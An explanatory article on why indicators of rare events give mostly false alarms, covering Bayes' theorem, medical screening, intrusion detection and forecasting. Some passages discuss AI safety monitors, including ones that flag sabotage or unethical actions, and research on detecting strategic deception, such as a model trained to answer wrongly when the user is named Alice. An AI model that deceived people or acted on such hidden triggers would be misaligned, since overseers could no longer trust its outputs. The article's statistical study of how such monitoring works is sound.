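# Why indicators of rare catastrophes give mostly false alarms, and where to set their trigger points

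## What risk indicators, base rates and predictive value are

A risk indicator is a measurement taken before a harm occurs, to learn whether the harm has become more likely. Examples include a blood test for a disease, a seismometer on a volcano, and a program that scores an AI system's actions for signs of sabotage. Most indicators produce a score, and their users choose a threshold, the lowest score that raises an alarm. Some users also commit in advance to an action, such as a review, added safeguards or a pause, once a reading reaches a stated level, called a trigger point.

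An indicator can miss a real event or raise a false alarm. A good indicator gives mostly true alarms when the event is common, but the same indicator can give hundreds or thousands of false alarms for each true one when the event is rare. Much of the evidence on how people misjudge this effect comes from medicine, where doctors test many healthy people to find a few sick ones.

### The four outcomes

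A case can be a patient, a week, a storm or a single action by a computer program. In each case the event is either present or absent, and the indicator either raises an alarm or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a detector screens 1,000,000 cases, of which 10 are true events, and raises an alarm for 95% of the true events and 1% of the harmless cases. On average, the cases divide as follows.

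| | Event present | Event absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9.5 true alarms | about 10,000 false alarms | about 10,010 |
| No alarm | 0.5 misses | about 989,990 correct silences | about 989,990 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases, or of all time periods, in which the event is present, regardless of what the indicator shows. Here it is 10 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000.

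Sensitivity is the share of true events for which the indicator raises an alarm, here 9.5 of 10, or 0.95. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases for which it raises an alarm, here 0.01. Specificity is the share of harmless cases for which it raises no alarm, here 0.99, so it and the false positive rate always add up to one. Each figure is calculated from one column of the table and doesn't depend on the size of the other column, so a developer can publish a sensitivity and a specificity without knowing how often the event occurs.

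The positive predictive value (PPV), called precision in machine learning, is the share of alarms in the top row that are true. The share that are false is the false alarm ratio, a term from the weather services. It is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, but the two can differ greatly. The detector has a false positive rate of 1% and a false alarm ratio of 99.9%.

Among 2,000,000 cases with 20 events, the detector catches 19 events on average and misses 1. Of the almost 2,000,000 harmless cases, 1 in 100 sets off an alarm, which adds about 20,000 false alarms. So only 19 of the roughly 20,019 alarms are true, or about 1 in 1,050.

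The detector is still useful. Before it runs, each case has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being an event. An alarm raises that chance nearly a hundredfold, to about 1 in 1,050, and silence lowers it to about 1 in 2,000,000. But a person who treats each alarm as a probable event will be wrong more than a thousand times for each time they are right.

### Reading the percentage backwards

The share of events that raise an alarm is the 9.5 true alarms divided by the 10 events, while the share of alarms that are events is the same 9.5 divided by all 10,010 alarms. The usual mistake is to read the first share, 95%, as the second.

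Physicians make this mistake too. The physician David Eddy asked doctors how likely a woman with a 1% risk of breast cancer was to have the disease after a positive mammogram. *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry* gives the test's sensitivity in his scenario as 79.2% and its specificity as 90.4%, which makes the right answer 7.7%. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) reports that 95 out of 100 physicians put the probability between 70% and 80%, which is about ten times too high and close to the sensitivity. Eddy called his respondents an informal group, so 95 out of 100 is not a careful estimate of how many doctors make this mistake.

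Casscells and colleagues had published a similar result in 1978. They asked how likely a person who tests positive is to have a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, if the test has a false positive rate of 5%. In 1,000 people there is 1 sick person, and about 50 healthy ones test positive, so the answer is about 1 in 51, or 2%. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reports that 18% of the respondents gave this answer and 45% answered 95%. The 45% seem to have subtracted the false positive rate from 100%, mistaking the share of healthy people who test positive for the share of positive results that are wrong. The question doesn't state the test's sensitivity, but even a test that caught every sick person would give only about 2%.

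Later studies support this result. Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues (2014) returned to the question decades later in *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*, and 14 of 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students answered correctly, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. More recently, *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found that many surgeons neglected the base rate to some degree when judging clinical scenarios.

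Stating the problem in counts reduces the error. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students at the University of Salzburg 15 problems of this type, some in percentages and some in counts. In counts, the mammogram problem is roughly this: 10 of 1,000 women have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive; 95 of the 990 women without cancer also test positive. The reader needs only the 8 and the 95 to see that 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer. The researchers scored an answer as correct only if both the number and the student's written reasoning were right. With percentages, students succeeded 16% or 28% of the time, depending on how much arithmetic the wording required. With counts, they succeeded 46% or 50% of the time.

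Gigerenzer and Hoffrage collected 433 answers from students on problems that stated the base rate, the sensitivity and the false positive rate as percentages. Only 69 were correct, while 99 gave the sensitivity or a figure within five points of it. When the same problems used counts, 55 of 445 answers contained that mistake. In a later study, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that physicians reached the right answer 46% of the time with counts. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* cites the pair's work for a figure of 10% when clinicians saw percentages.

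Counts help people answer such questions, but it is less certain by how much. The psychologists Cosmides and Tooby rewrote the Casscells question using counts and got 72% correct answers, compared with 18% for the original. But their version also spelled out that the test catches everyone who has the disease and that the people tested were picked by lottery, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the counts. Johnson and Tubau describe performance on count problems as varying widely between studies and generally unimpressive. Psychologists also disagree about why counts help. Cosmides and Tooby proposed that the mind evolved a faculty for reasoning about things it can count. Their critics think counts only make it clear which groups are subsets of which. Both sides accept that the counts have to come from one population. Suppose a product sheet states that a detector flags 95 of every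 100 attacks and 1 of every 100 harmless actions. Those counts come from two separate groups, so the reader still can't tell how many of the alarms are attacks.

### Doing better than the base rate alone

*The Law of Chance as Applied to Diagnostic Tests*, an unsigned medical note from 1914, worked through this arithmetic in count tables long before psychologists studied it. One table concerns a test for poliomyelitis or meningitis that is right 95% of the time, both for people with the disease and for people without it. A doctor applies it to 1,000 feverish patients, 20 of whom have the disease. The test finds 19 of the 20 but also reacts in 49 of the other 980, so about 70% of the positive results are wrong. The note also gives a hypothetical rabies test that errs only once in a thousand uses. Applied to the entire population, it would still give about a thousand false diagnoses for each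 correct one.

The same note explained why doctors who use such tests often fail to notice. They tend to try a new test on patients they already suspect of having the disease. If the test is 90% reliable and 900 of 1,000 patients are sick, only 1 positive result in 82 is wrong. If a doctor gives the same test to all his patients, and 100 in 1,000 are sick, half of the positive results are wrong. A trial on a group with many true cases can therefore measure sensitivity and specificity quite well and still lead people to greatly overestimate how often an alarm will be correct in ordinary use.

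*Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955) turned this into a standard for practical prediction. Meehl and Rosen were writing for clinical psychologists, who used test scores to help decide how to classify and treat patients. Base rates from past records often allow accurate predictions on their own. For example, if nearly all patients of some type recover, a clinician who always predicts recovery will nearly always be right. Meehl and Rosen argued that a test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone. They added that hardly anyone could check whether existing tests met this standard, because published reports almost never gave the base rates.

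The detector in the table fails the standard badly. Someone who believed each of its alarms would make about 10,000 errors, while someone who ignored it and declared all 1,000,000 cases harmless would make only 10. *Accuracy and Predictive Values* (Eisenberg, 1995) defines accuracy as the share of all cases that a test classifies correctly. By this measure, the detector scores 99.0% and never raising an alarm scores 99.999%. High accuracy is therefore not a reason to use an indicator of rare events, because doing nothing achieves it too. However, accuracy gives a missed catastrophe the same weight as a wasted inspection. If a missed catastrophe does enough additional harm, an indicator that loses on accuracy can still be worth having.

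*Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that Meehl and Rosen also noticed their colleagues treating a sign's sensitivity as its predictive value. Subjects in that study were tested for the same error outside artificial word problems. They judged personality, tried to be accurate, and supplied the base rates themselves, but still equated the two probabilities. This is evidence against the idea that people make the error only because an experimenter gives them unfamiliar figures.

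### Three things people call a false alarm

Some false alarms occur because the instrument malfunctions or the person interpreting the reading makes a mistake. The 1914 note cites a physician named Wolbarst, who compared different examiners' results on the Wassermann test, a blood test for syphilis. The examiners disagreed in 11 of 37 cases. Six disagreements concerned indistinct reactions, and the other five were flat contradictions, in which at least one examiner must have been wrong. Better equipment, better training or repeating the test can remove such errors.

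In other false alarms, the reading is correct but the condition is harmless, or is not the one people fear. A chemist may correctly find sugar in the urine of a patient who does not have diabetes. *The Law of Chance as Applied to Diagnostic Tests* explains that a test detects a feature that goes along with a disease, not the disease itself, and that other conditions can share the feature. Similarly, a monitor may be right that an AI system deleted files, but the user may have asked it to. Repeating the measurement would give the same correct reading, so someone has to find out something else about the case.

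People also speak of a false alarm when the danger was real but no harm followed. Suppose a flood warning goes out, the river rises to the top of the levee, and the levee holds. The alarm was false if we define the event as a flooded town, but true if we define it as a river high enough to flood the town. The detector example uses the second kind of definition, in which the event is the presence of the danger, whether or not it causes harm.

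The choice of what counts as a true alarm matters most when people act on the alarm and prevent the disaster. Suppose engineers reinforce the levee each time the warning sounds, and the town doesn't flood for thirty years. Someone who counts only floods will classify every warning as false and compute a PPV of zero, even though the indicator may have saved the town several times.

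## Why most alarms are false when the event is rare

Once people agree on what counts as a true alarm, the base rate, the sensitivity and the false positive rate determine what share of alarms are true. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, combines them.

### Bayes' theorem and its odds form

Write b for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false positive rate, and suppose an indicator screens N cases. The event is present in N × b of them, and the indicator raises an alarm for a share s of those, so there are N × b × s true alarms. The other N × (1 − b) cases are harmless and produce N × (1 − b) × f false alarms. When we divide the true alarms by all the alarms to get the PPV, N appears in every term and cancels:

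PPV = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

For the detector in the earlier table, where b is 0.00001, s is 0.95 and f is 0.01, the formula gives the same 1 in 1,050 as the counts did.

The same rule is easier to use with odds. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 4 means odds of 1 to 3. The odds that an alarm is true are the true alarms divided by the false alarms, or (b × s) / ((1 − b) × f). This splits into two factors. One is b / (1 − b), the odds of the event before anyone reads the indicator, or prior odds. The other is s / f, the likelihood ratio. So:

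odds after an alarm = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The detector has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.01, or 95. Its prior odds are 1 to 99,999, so the odds after an alarm are 95 to 99,999, or about 1 to 1,050. Odds and probabilities are almost equal when they are this small, so multiplying the prior probability of 1 in 100,000 by 95 gives almost the same result.

A blood test that looks for many cancers at once has a likelihood ratio similar to the detector's but a much higher PPV. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of this test in England. In the first round, 70,325 people took the test, and it had a likelihood ratio of 84.9. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 1,127 of these people within a year, so the prior odds were about 1 to 61. Multiplying by 84.9 gives odds of about 1.4 to 1, or a PPV of 58%, and 419 of the 722 positive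 results were correct. An alarm from the detector is slightly stronger evidence than a positive result on this test, but only about 0.1% of the detector's alarms are true because its event is some 1,600 times rarer.

A test's likelihood ratio can differ between groups of people, although the formula treats it as independent of the base rate. By the third yearly round of the trial, the likelihood ratio had dropped to 54.0, while the base rate had hardly changed. The first round could catch cancers that had gone undiagnosed for years, which may explain part of the drop.

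This table gives the PPV for a range of base rates and likelihood ratios.

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio 10 | Likelihood ratio 100 | Likelihood ratio 1,000 | Likelihood ratio 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.10% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.10% | 1.0% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.10% | 9.1% |

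Half of the alarms are true when the likelihood ratio (sensitivity divided by the false positive rate) is about one divided by the base rate. Since sensitivity can't exceed 1, the false positive rate can't be higher than roughly the base rate. If the event is one in a million, the indicator can misfire on at most about one harmless case in a million for half of its alarms to be true.

Some evidence is strong enough to outweigh the rarity of the event. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, gives the example of DNA profiles, which match by chance with a probability of about 1 in 10^12. Even if only one person in a million is guilty, a match is about a million times more likely to be right than wrong, leaving aside laboratory mistakes.

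The table also helps in reading published figures for AI monitors. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict a language model's unethical actions in advance, counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of the unethical cases and at least 70% of its alarms are true. It calculates the share of true alarms for a base rate of 8%, the rate of malicious requests from users. *PreAct-Bench* uses this as the closest substitute for the rate at which models misbehave, and acknowledges that the two aren't the same. A monitor that barely met both conditions would have a likelihood ratio of about 27. If models misbehaved in 1 case in 100,000, only about 1 in 3,700 of its alarms would be true.

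### Why the false positive rate matters most

If the detector caught every event, it would raise 10 true alarms per 1,000,000 cases instead of 9.5, but still about 10,000 false ones. The PPV would rise from about 1 in 1,050 to about 1 in 1,000.

Suppose the engineer leaves the sensitivity at 0.95 and divides the false positive rate by ten. About 1,000 false alarms remain, and the PPV rises almost tenfold, to about 0.94%. Dividing by ten again brings it to 8.7%. After that, each division raises the PPV by a smaller factor, because true alarms make up a larger share of the total. The next division by ten gives 49%, and one more gives 90%.

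Doubling the sensitivity raises the likelihood ratio as much as halving the false positive rate does. But a sensitivity of 0.95 can rise by only about a twentieth, while a false positive rate of 1% can fall a thousandfold or more. An engineer can therefore raise the PPV by making the detector less sensitive, if that lowers the false positive rate enough. If a stricter threshold cut the sensitivity to 0.5 and the false positive rate to 1 in 10,000, the PPV would be 4.8%, about fifty times higher than before. The cancer test makes a similar trade, giving a false positive for only 0.44% of people without cancer but missing 63% of the cancers in the first round. Whether such a trade is worth making depends on how much harm a miss would do.

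### Axelsson's intrusion detector

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this arithmetic to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Its computers write 1,000,000 log entries a day. Intruders attempt two break-ins a day, and each leaves traces in ten entries. The base rate is therefore 20 in 1,000,000, or 2 in 100,000.

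If the program detects every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it detects only 70% of intrusions at the same false positive rate, 58% of its alarms are still real. But if the false positive rate is 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson thought that nobody would care about an alarm at that rate.

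Most of these inputs were assumptions. Axelsson wrote that figures on real intrusion attempts were hard to find, and he called his probabilities subjective. He estimated the ten records per intrusion from data he had collected earlier on the traces break-ins leave in one operating system. He had no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, so in a longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), he relied on research about operators of power stations, paper mills and similar plants. That research suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms were false.

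The longer version also compares Axelsson's required false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 with published tests of real detectors. Several had rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. At the imagined site, between about 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would have been true. The best detectors came close to the requirement, but Axelsson was unsure whether they would do as well outside the tests. He expected the problem to get worse because faster computers write more records of harmless activity and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly, which would lower the base rate.

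### What counts as one case

Axelsson treated every ten records as one event, so his site has 100,000 events a day. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, there would be one false alarm a day, compared with two intrusions.

Suppose instead that the program classifies each record separately, with perfect detection and the same false positive rate. It now raises about 10 false alarms and 20 true ones a day. Two-thirds of the alarms are still true, but the 20 true alarms come from only two break-ins. If the false alarms are unrelated, an officer who groups the alarms by incident has 12 incidents to investigate, and only 2 are real. Axelsson called this the unit of analysis problem and admitted that he had largely avoided it.

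The choice of unit matters even more when a single alarm leads a person to review a whole session. Suppose the 1,000,000 cases in the earlier table are steps taken by an AI agent in 5,000 sessions of 200 steps each, and the 10 harmful steps occur in 10 different sessions. The base rate rises from 1 in 100,000 steps to 1 in 500 sessions, but the detector can raise a false alarm at any of the 200 steps in a harmless session. If its errors are independent, 87% of the harmless sessions will contain at least one false alarm. A reviewer would have to read about 4,330 of the 5,000 sessions to find the 10 harmful ones.

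A developer can avoid this surprise by measuring errors in the unit that people will act on. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, studied a monitor that checks a language model's output step by step and raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a threshold. They counted a safe output as a false alarm if it triggered the alarm at any step. They used labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the share of safe outputs with an alarm below a set limit, such as 5%. The limit therefore accounts for the many chances for a false alarm within one output.

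When people check an indicator on a schedule, each period of time is a separate case. Suppose a dangerous condition arises in one year out of 1,000, and people check for it every week using an indicator with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 1%. Over 1,000 years, they would get about 520 false alarms and about one true alarm. A single yearly review of all the records, with the same error rates, would give about 10 false alarms for each true one, but it could come months too late.

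### Repeated checks and many indicators

A weekly check with a 1% false positive rate gives no alarm in 99% of harmless weeks. If the weeks are independent, the chance of 52 harmless weeks in a row without an alarm is 0.99^52, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. An organisation that watches twenty such indicators should expect about ten false alarms a year (20 × 52 × 0.01).

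The 41% is correct only if errors are independent, although the average of ten is correct either way. If one indicator's errors come in runs, because some harmless change disrupts it for weeks at a time, the average number of false alarms stays the same, but more years have none.

Tests of whole AI models have fewer chances to raise a false alarm, because a developer may run each test only once per model. But if a developer runs twenty independent tests, each with a 1% false positive rate, about 18% of harmless models will fail at least one.

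White and Algeri (2023), in *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result*, did the same calculation for patients who follow American guidelines on screening for five cancers and six sexually transmitted diseases. They estimated that 85.5% of healthy women and 38.9% of healthy men in their baseline groups would get at least one false positive in a lifetime. The false positive rates of single tests ranged from 0.2% to 20.7%. The estimates assume that a person's results are independent across screenings and diseases, and that the false positive rate never changes.

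Patient records suggest that assuming a constant false-positive rate across repeated checks can be badly wrong. In *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms*, 4.1% of women had a false positive at their first mammography visit. At that rate, 34% would have had at least one after ten independent visits. The study's figure was 18.2%, because the rate at later visits was only about 1.4% to 2.2%. The accuracy of the repeated-check formula therefore depends on the rate used, and the rate on the first check may not be typical.

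A system that raises an alarm only when many indicators agree can still give mostly false alarms if it checks enough indicators. Pollanen examines a surveillance system that compares each person with 1,000 suspicious attributes, such as places visited or payments made. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute, and so matches 5 on average. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But if the system flags anyone who matches at least 15 of the 1,000, nearly 7 × 10^32 sets of 15 can trigger an alarm, and an innocent person's chance of being flagged rises to about 1 in 4,400. In a city of a million innocent people, Pollanen calculates, the system would flag about 226. If the city also contained 10 real targets and the system flagged them all, about 4% of its alarms would be true.

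Adding data makes this system worse unless someone also raises the threshold. With the threshold at 15, doubling the number of attributes from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the expected number of false alarms from 226 to about 83,000. Pollanen concludes that beyond a critical scale no adjustment of the threshold can prevent failure, but his formula doesn't support a claim that strong for a system of fixed size. With 1,000 attributes, raising the threshold to 20 would cut the expected number of false alarms to less than one, though the system would then miss targets with 15 to 19 matches. Pollanen also calls a system unreliable once it is almost certain to flag at least one innocent person. By that standard, a system that flags ten criminals and one innocent person in a city of a million could count as a failure, even though 91% of its alarms are true.

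Pollanen had no data from working surveillance systems to test the model on, and his basic calculation assumes that matches are independent. But someone who lives near one suspicious place probably passes others too. Such correlation increases false alarms under a rule that requires many matches at once, because a person with one chance match is likely to have more. It reduces them when any single indicator can raise the alarm, because errors that occur together set off fewer separate alarms. Whether adding indicators helps or hurts therefore depends on the rule that combines them.

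### What silence means

When an event is rare, an indicator is nearly always correct when it raises no alarm. At Axelsson's site, even a program that never detected an intrusion would be correct in about 99.998% of the cases where it raised no alarm. Axelsson called this the base-rate fallacy in reverse.

The cancer trial is a less extreme example. In its first round, 98.98% of negative results were correct, although the test missed 708 of the 1,127 cancers. If a doctor had tested no one and told all 70,325 participants that they would not be diagnosed with cancer within a year, the doctor would have been right 98.4% of the time.

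A better measure is how much an indicator's silence lowers the odds of the event. Silence multiplies the odds by the share of events the indicator misses divided by the share of harmless cases in which it stays silent. This factor is 0.63 for the cancer test, so a negative result lowers a participant's risk from 1.6% to 1.0%. For the detector it is 0.05 / 0.99, or about one twentieth. An indicator that raises alarms at random has a factor of 1, so its silence doesn't change the odds.

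In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts, 100 of which predicted tornadoes, and claimed that between 95.6% and 98.6% were accurate, according to the US National Weather Service in *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*. Murphy (1996) explains in *The Finley Affair* that these percentages counted every correct forecast of no tornado as a success. Tornadoes occurred in only 51 of the 2,803 cases, so Finley could have been right 98.2% of the time by never predicting one.

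His forecasts did contain information. *Finley Tornados*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, gives an odds ratio of about 45, which means that the odds of a tornado were about 45 times as high after a forecast of "tornado" as after a forecast of "no tornado". But the page leaves out the base rate and describes the ratio as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit. That is impossible, because there were 100 tornado forecasts and only 51 tornadoes, so at least 49 of the forecasts were false alarms.

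If a catastrophe has never happened, an indicator can only have been right by not raising an alarm. A weekly indicator that raises no alarms in ten years without a catastrophe is correct 520 times in a row, but a disconnected sensor would have the same record.

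## Which of the numbers can be known when catastrophes almost never happen

Of the three inputs to the PPV, the false positive rate is the easiest to measure, because ten years without a catastrophe still provide plenty of evidence about how often an indicator gives false alarms. They provide little evidence about whether it would catch a real catastrophe, so developers usually have to estimate sensitivity from staged or milder events. The base rate is largely a matter of judgement.

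### Measuring the false positive rate

When nearly every case is harmless, nearly every alarm is false, and the share of cases that raise an alarm is almost the same as the false positive rate, f. In the earlier notation, that share is b × s + (1 − b) × f, which equals f + b × (s − f). If the indicator is at least as likely to react to a true event as to a harmless case, the second term is zero or positive. The overall alarm rate is then an upper limit on f, and an operator can calculate it without investigating any alarms.

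The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimated the rate of false positives in its Covid-19 testing survey more precisely than the rate of missed infections. ONS's *Accuracy and confidence* (2021) gives a specificity of at least 99.995%, or at most 1 false positive per 20,000 uninfected people, but places the sensitivity, the share of infected people who test positive, only between 85% and 95%. According to ONS, the specificity figure came from about five and a half months of the survey's own data.

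Low false positive rates take longer to measure. If n harmless cases produce no alarm, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives this "rule of three" for drug trials in which nobody suffers a suspected side effect. The 3 comes from solving (1 − f)^n = 0.05, where f is the false positive rate that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no alarm. The solution is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that a monitor gives a false alarm in fewer than one in a million harmless cases, its operator needs about 3 million harmless cases without an alarm.

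A busy monitor can collect that many, but a weekly indicator gives only 520 readings in ten years. If 5 of them are false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 0.3% to 2.2%. The rate can also change when the harmless cases change, for example after a software update. An operator who gets many false alarms a day will notice the change quickly.

### Sensitivity and spectrum bias

True events can be scarce even in very large records. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* (Coley, Liao and colleagues, 2023) used 9,610,318 mental health visits to build a model that predicts suicide within 90 days. Only 2,318 of those visits preceded a suicide. When events are this scarce, researchers want to use all of them both to build the model and to test it, which can make the model look too good. The bootstrap, a standard correction,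 estimated an 88% chance that the model would give a higher score to a random visit that preceded a suicide than to a random visit that did not. On later visits the figure was 81%. The bootstrap also overstated the sensitivity and the PPV, although two other ways of testing the model gave accurate results.

If a catastrophe has never happened, developers have to test an indicator on staged or milder events. Either choice can lead to spectrum bias, an error that arises when the cases in a trial are easier or harder to classify than those the indicator will face in use. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that many conditions come in degrees, and that tests make most of their errors on people near the dividing line. Their example is a pregnancy test evaluated at an antenatal clinic, where women are either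 clearly pregnant or, if they came with a friend, very probably not. In the wider community, some women are in the first days of pregnancy, and the test will miss more of them.

In a second hypothetical example, researchers evaluate a test for bacterial infection on hospital patients with the infection and on orthopaedic patients without it. They find that its sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In the general population, the same test has a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with cold symptoms have the infection, the first pair of figures gives a PPV of 78% and the second gives 50%.

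Staged events have caused this problem in practice. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* criticises a laboratory study of police officers trained to recognise people on drugs. The study highlighted results from volunteers who took three and six times the usual prescription dose. For every drug tested at different doses, the officers did worse at the lower dose.

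Spectrum bias can move sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions. Usher-Smith and colleagues also simulated a population in which everyone's measurements shifted downwards, which made the disease rarer. Sensitivity fell, but specificity and the likelihood ratio rose, because fewer healthy people were near the dividing line. This is a good reason to take the false positive rate from ordinary operation rather than from the trial that measured the sensitivity.

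AI developers may also not know whether a staged event is a true example. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) consider detectors for strategic deception, in which an AI system tries to give people false beliefs in order to achieve something. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, but such a model may only be producing a trained response to a name. Other researchers ask a model to play a deceptive character, but it may simply be following instructions. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label. A detector could catch every staged case and miss the real ones, and a detector that recognised strategic deception perfectly might not react to a trained response.

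More staged tests of the same kind don't solve this. If a detector catches all of 60 staged attacks, the rule of three limits its miss rate to about 5%, but only for attacks like those 60. Measured sensitivity can change a lot with the test set. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches reports of side effects for duplicates. For medicines, its sensitivity ranged from 40% on one test set to 86% on another. Barrett and colleagues measured its PPV more directly, by having people review a random selection of the pairs it had flagged, and 54% were real duplicates. Reviewing flagged cases works well when about half are true, but reviewers may never find a true one when only 1 in 100,000 is.

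### Building a test set for rare events

Noren, Meldau and Ellenius (2025), in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, warn that test sets can make a program look better than it is if they have an unrealistic balance of true and harmless cases or lack difficult true cases. They recommend, among other things, designing the test set carefully, using statistics that account for the base rate, and examining individual cases in a structured way as well as calculating overall scores.

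If half the cases in a test set were true events, 99% of the alarms from the detector in the first table would be true, compared with about 0.1% at the original base rate. Anyone who knows the sensitivity and the false positive rate can convert one figure into the other, but a small balanced test set may not measure the false positive rate well enough. With 200 harmless cases, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% would give only about 2 false alarms. Detectors with rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 would probably both give none, so the test results would not distinguish them.

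In the RARE25 competition, teams built programs to find early cancerous changes in patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet. The organisers tested the programs on a large set of data with a realistic share of true cases. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) reports that every team's PPV was below 4% when the programs had to be highly sensitive, although several teams had scored well on the measures used for ranking.

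### Why the base rate is a judgement

The rule of three also gives an upper limit on the base rate of an event that has never happened. Fifty years without a catastrophe are compatible with any annual probability up to about 6%, including one in a million. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule's use in drug regulation and notes that it can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. The limit also assumes that next year will resemble the last fifty, which is doubtful for a new technology.

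Developers can run a language model as many times as their budget allows, but this helps only if the event isn't too rare. To measure a rate to within about 10%, they need to observe about 100 events, because a count of 100 typically varies by about 10 by chance. For an event that occurs once in a billion runs, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates that simple sampling would take about 100 billion runs.

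Sometimes a theory can replace the missing record. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of asteroids in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency depends on size, so they can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable model for AI catastrophes, which depend on future technology and on how people govern it.

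Even a base rate calculated from millions of records can change. In the data that Coley and colleagues used, 24 of every 100,000 visits in the earlier period preceded a suicide, but only 19 in the later one.

### Carrying the uncertainty through to the PPV

Suppose a developer puts the base rate between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000, the sensitivity between 0.3 and 0.95, and the false positive rate between 0.005 and 0.02. The values least favourable to the indicator give a PPV of about 0.00015%, or 1 true alarm in about 670,000. The most favourable values give about 1.9%, or 1 in 54.

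With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.01, the PPV is 0.06%. The table shows how the PPV changes when one input varies across its range and the other two stay at these values.

| Input that varies | Lowest PPV | Highest PPV | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, 0.3 to 0.95 | 0.03% | 0.095% | about 3 |
| False positive rate, 0.02 to 0.005 | 0.03% | 0.12% | about 4 |
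| Base rate, 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 | 0.0006% | 0.6% | about 1,000 |

Most of the uncertainty in the PPV comes from the base rate. Even if the developer measured the other two inputs perfectly, the PPV would be uncertain by a factor of about 1,000. But at least 98% of the alarms are false across the entire range, so the developer can be confident that most alarms will be false without knowing how many are true. The workload is also fairly predictable, because the number of alarms depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. A million cases will produce roughly 5,000 to 20,000 alarms.

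### The "double whammy" of low prevalence

*The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* (Fanshawe and Fazel, 2021) describes two obstacles to predicting rare outcomes such as suicide. Researchers need very large samples to find out whether a risk factor matters, and even a factor that clearly matters may leave the positive predictive value (PPV) low.

Suppose 1% of people without a risk factor have some outcome, and the factor doubles that risk. If half the population has the factor, a study needs more than 5,000 people for a 90% chance of detecting the doubled risk. If only 10% have it, the study needs more than 14,000. The number of outcomes matters most, and 5,000 people in the first case would produce only about 75. If the outcome were a thousand times rarer, that study would need about a thousand times as many people, or more than 5 million.

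A model with many risk factors needs still more data. Fanshawe and Fazel cite a rule of thumb of at least ten outcomes per risk factor. One suicide study examined 2,978 factors with 222 suicides, and another examined 272 factors with 33.

A larger sample does not remove the other obstacle. When the base rate is 1%, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of 11 to raise a person's probability to 10%, 33 to raise it to 25%, and 99 to raise it to 50%. Fanshawe and Fazel think that likelihood ratios this large may be unachievable in suicide prediction. The cancer blood test described earlier had a ratio of 84.9, so how hard they are to achieve depends on the field. But for an event with a base rate of 1 in 100,000, raising the probability even to 10% requires a ratio of about 11,000.

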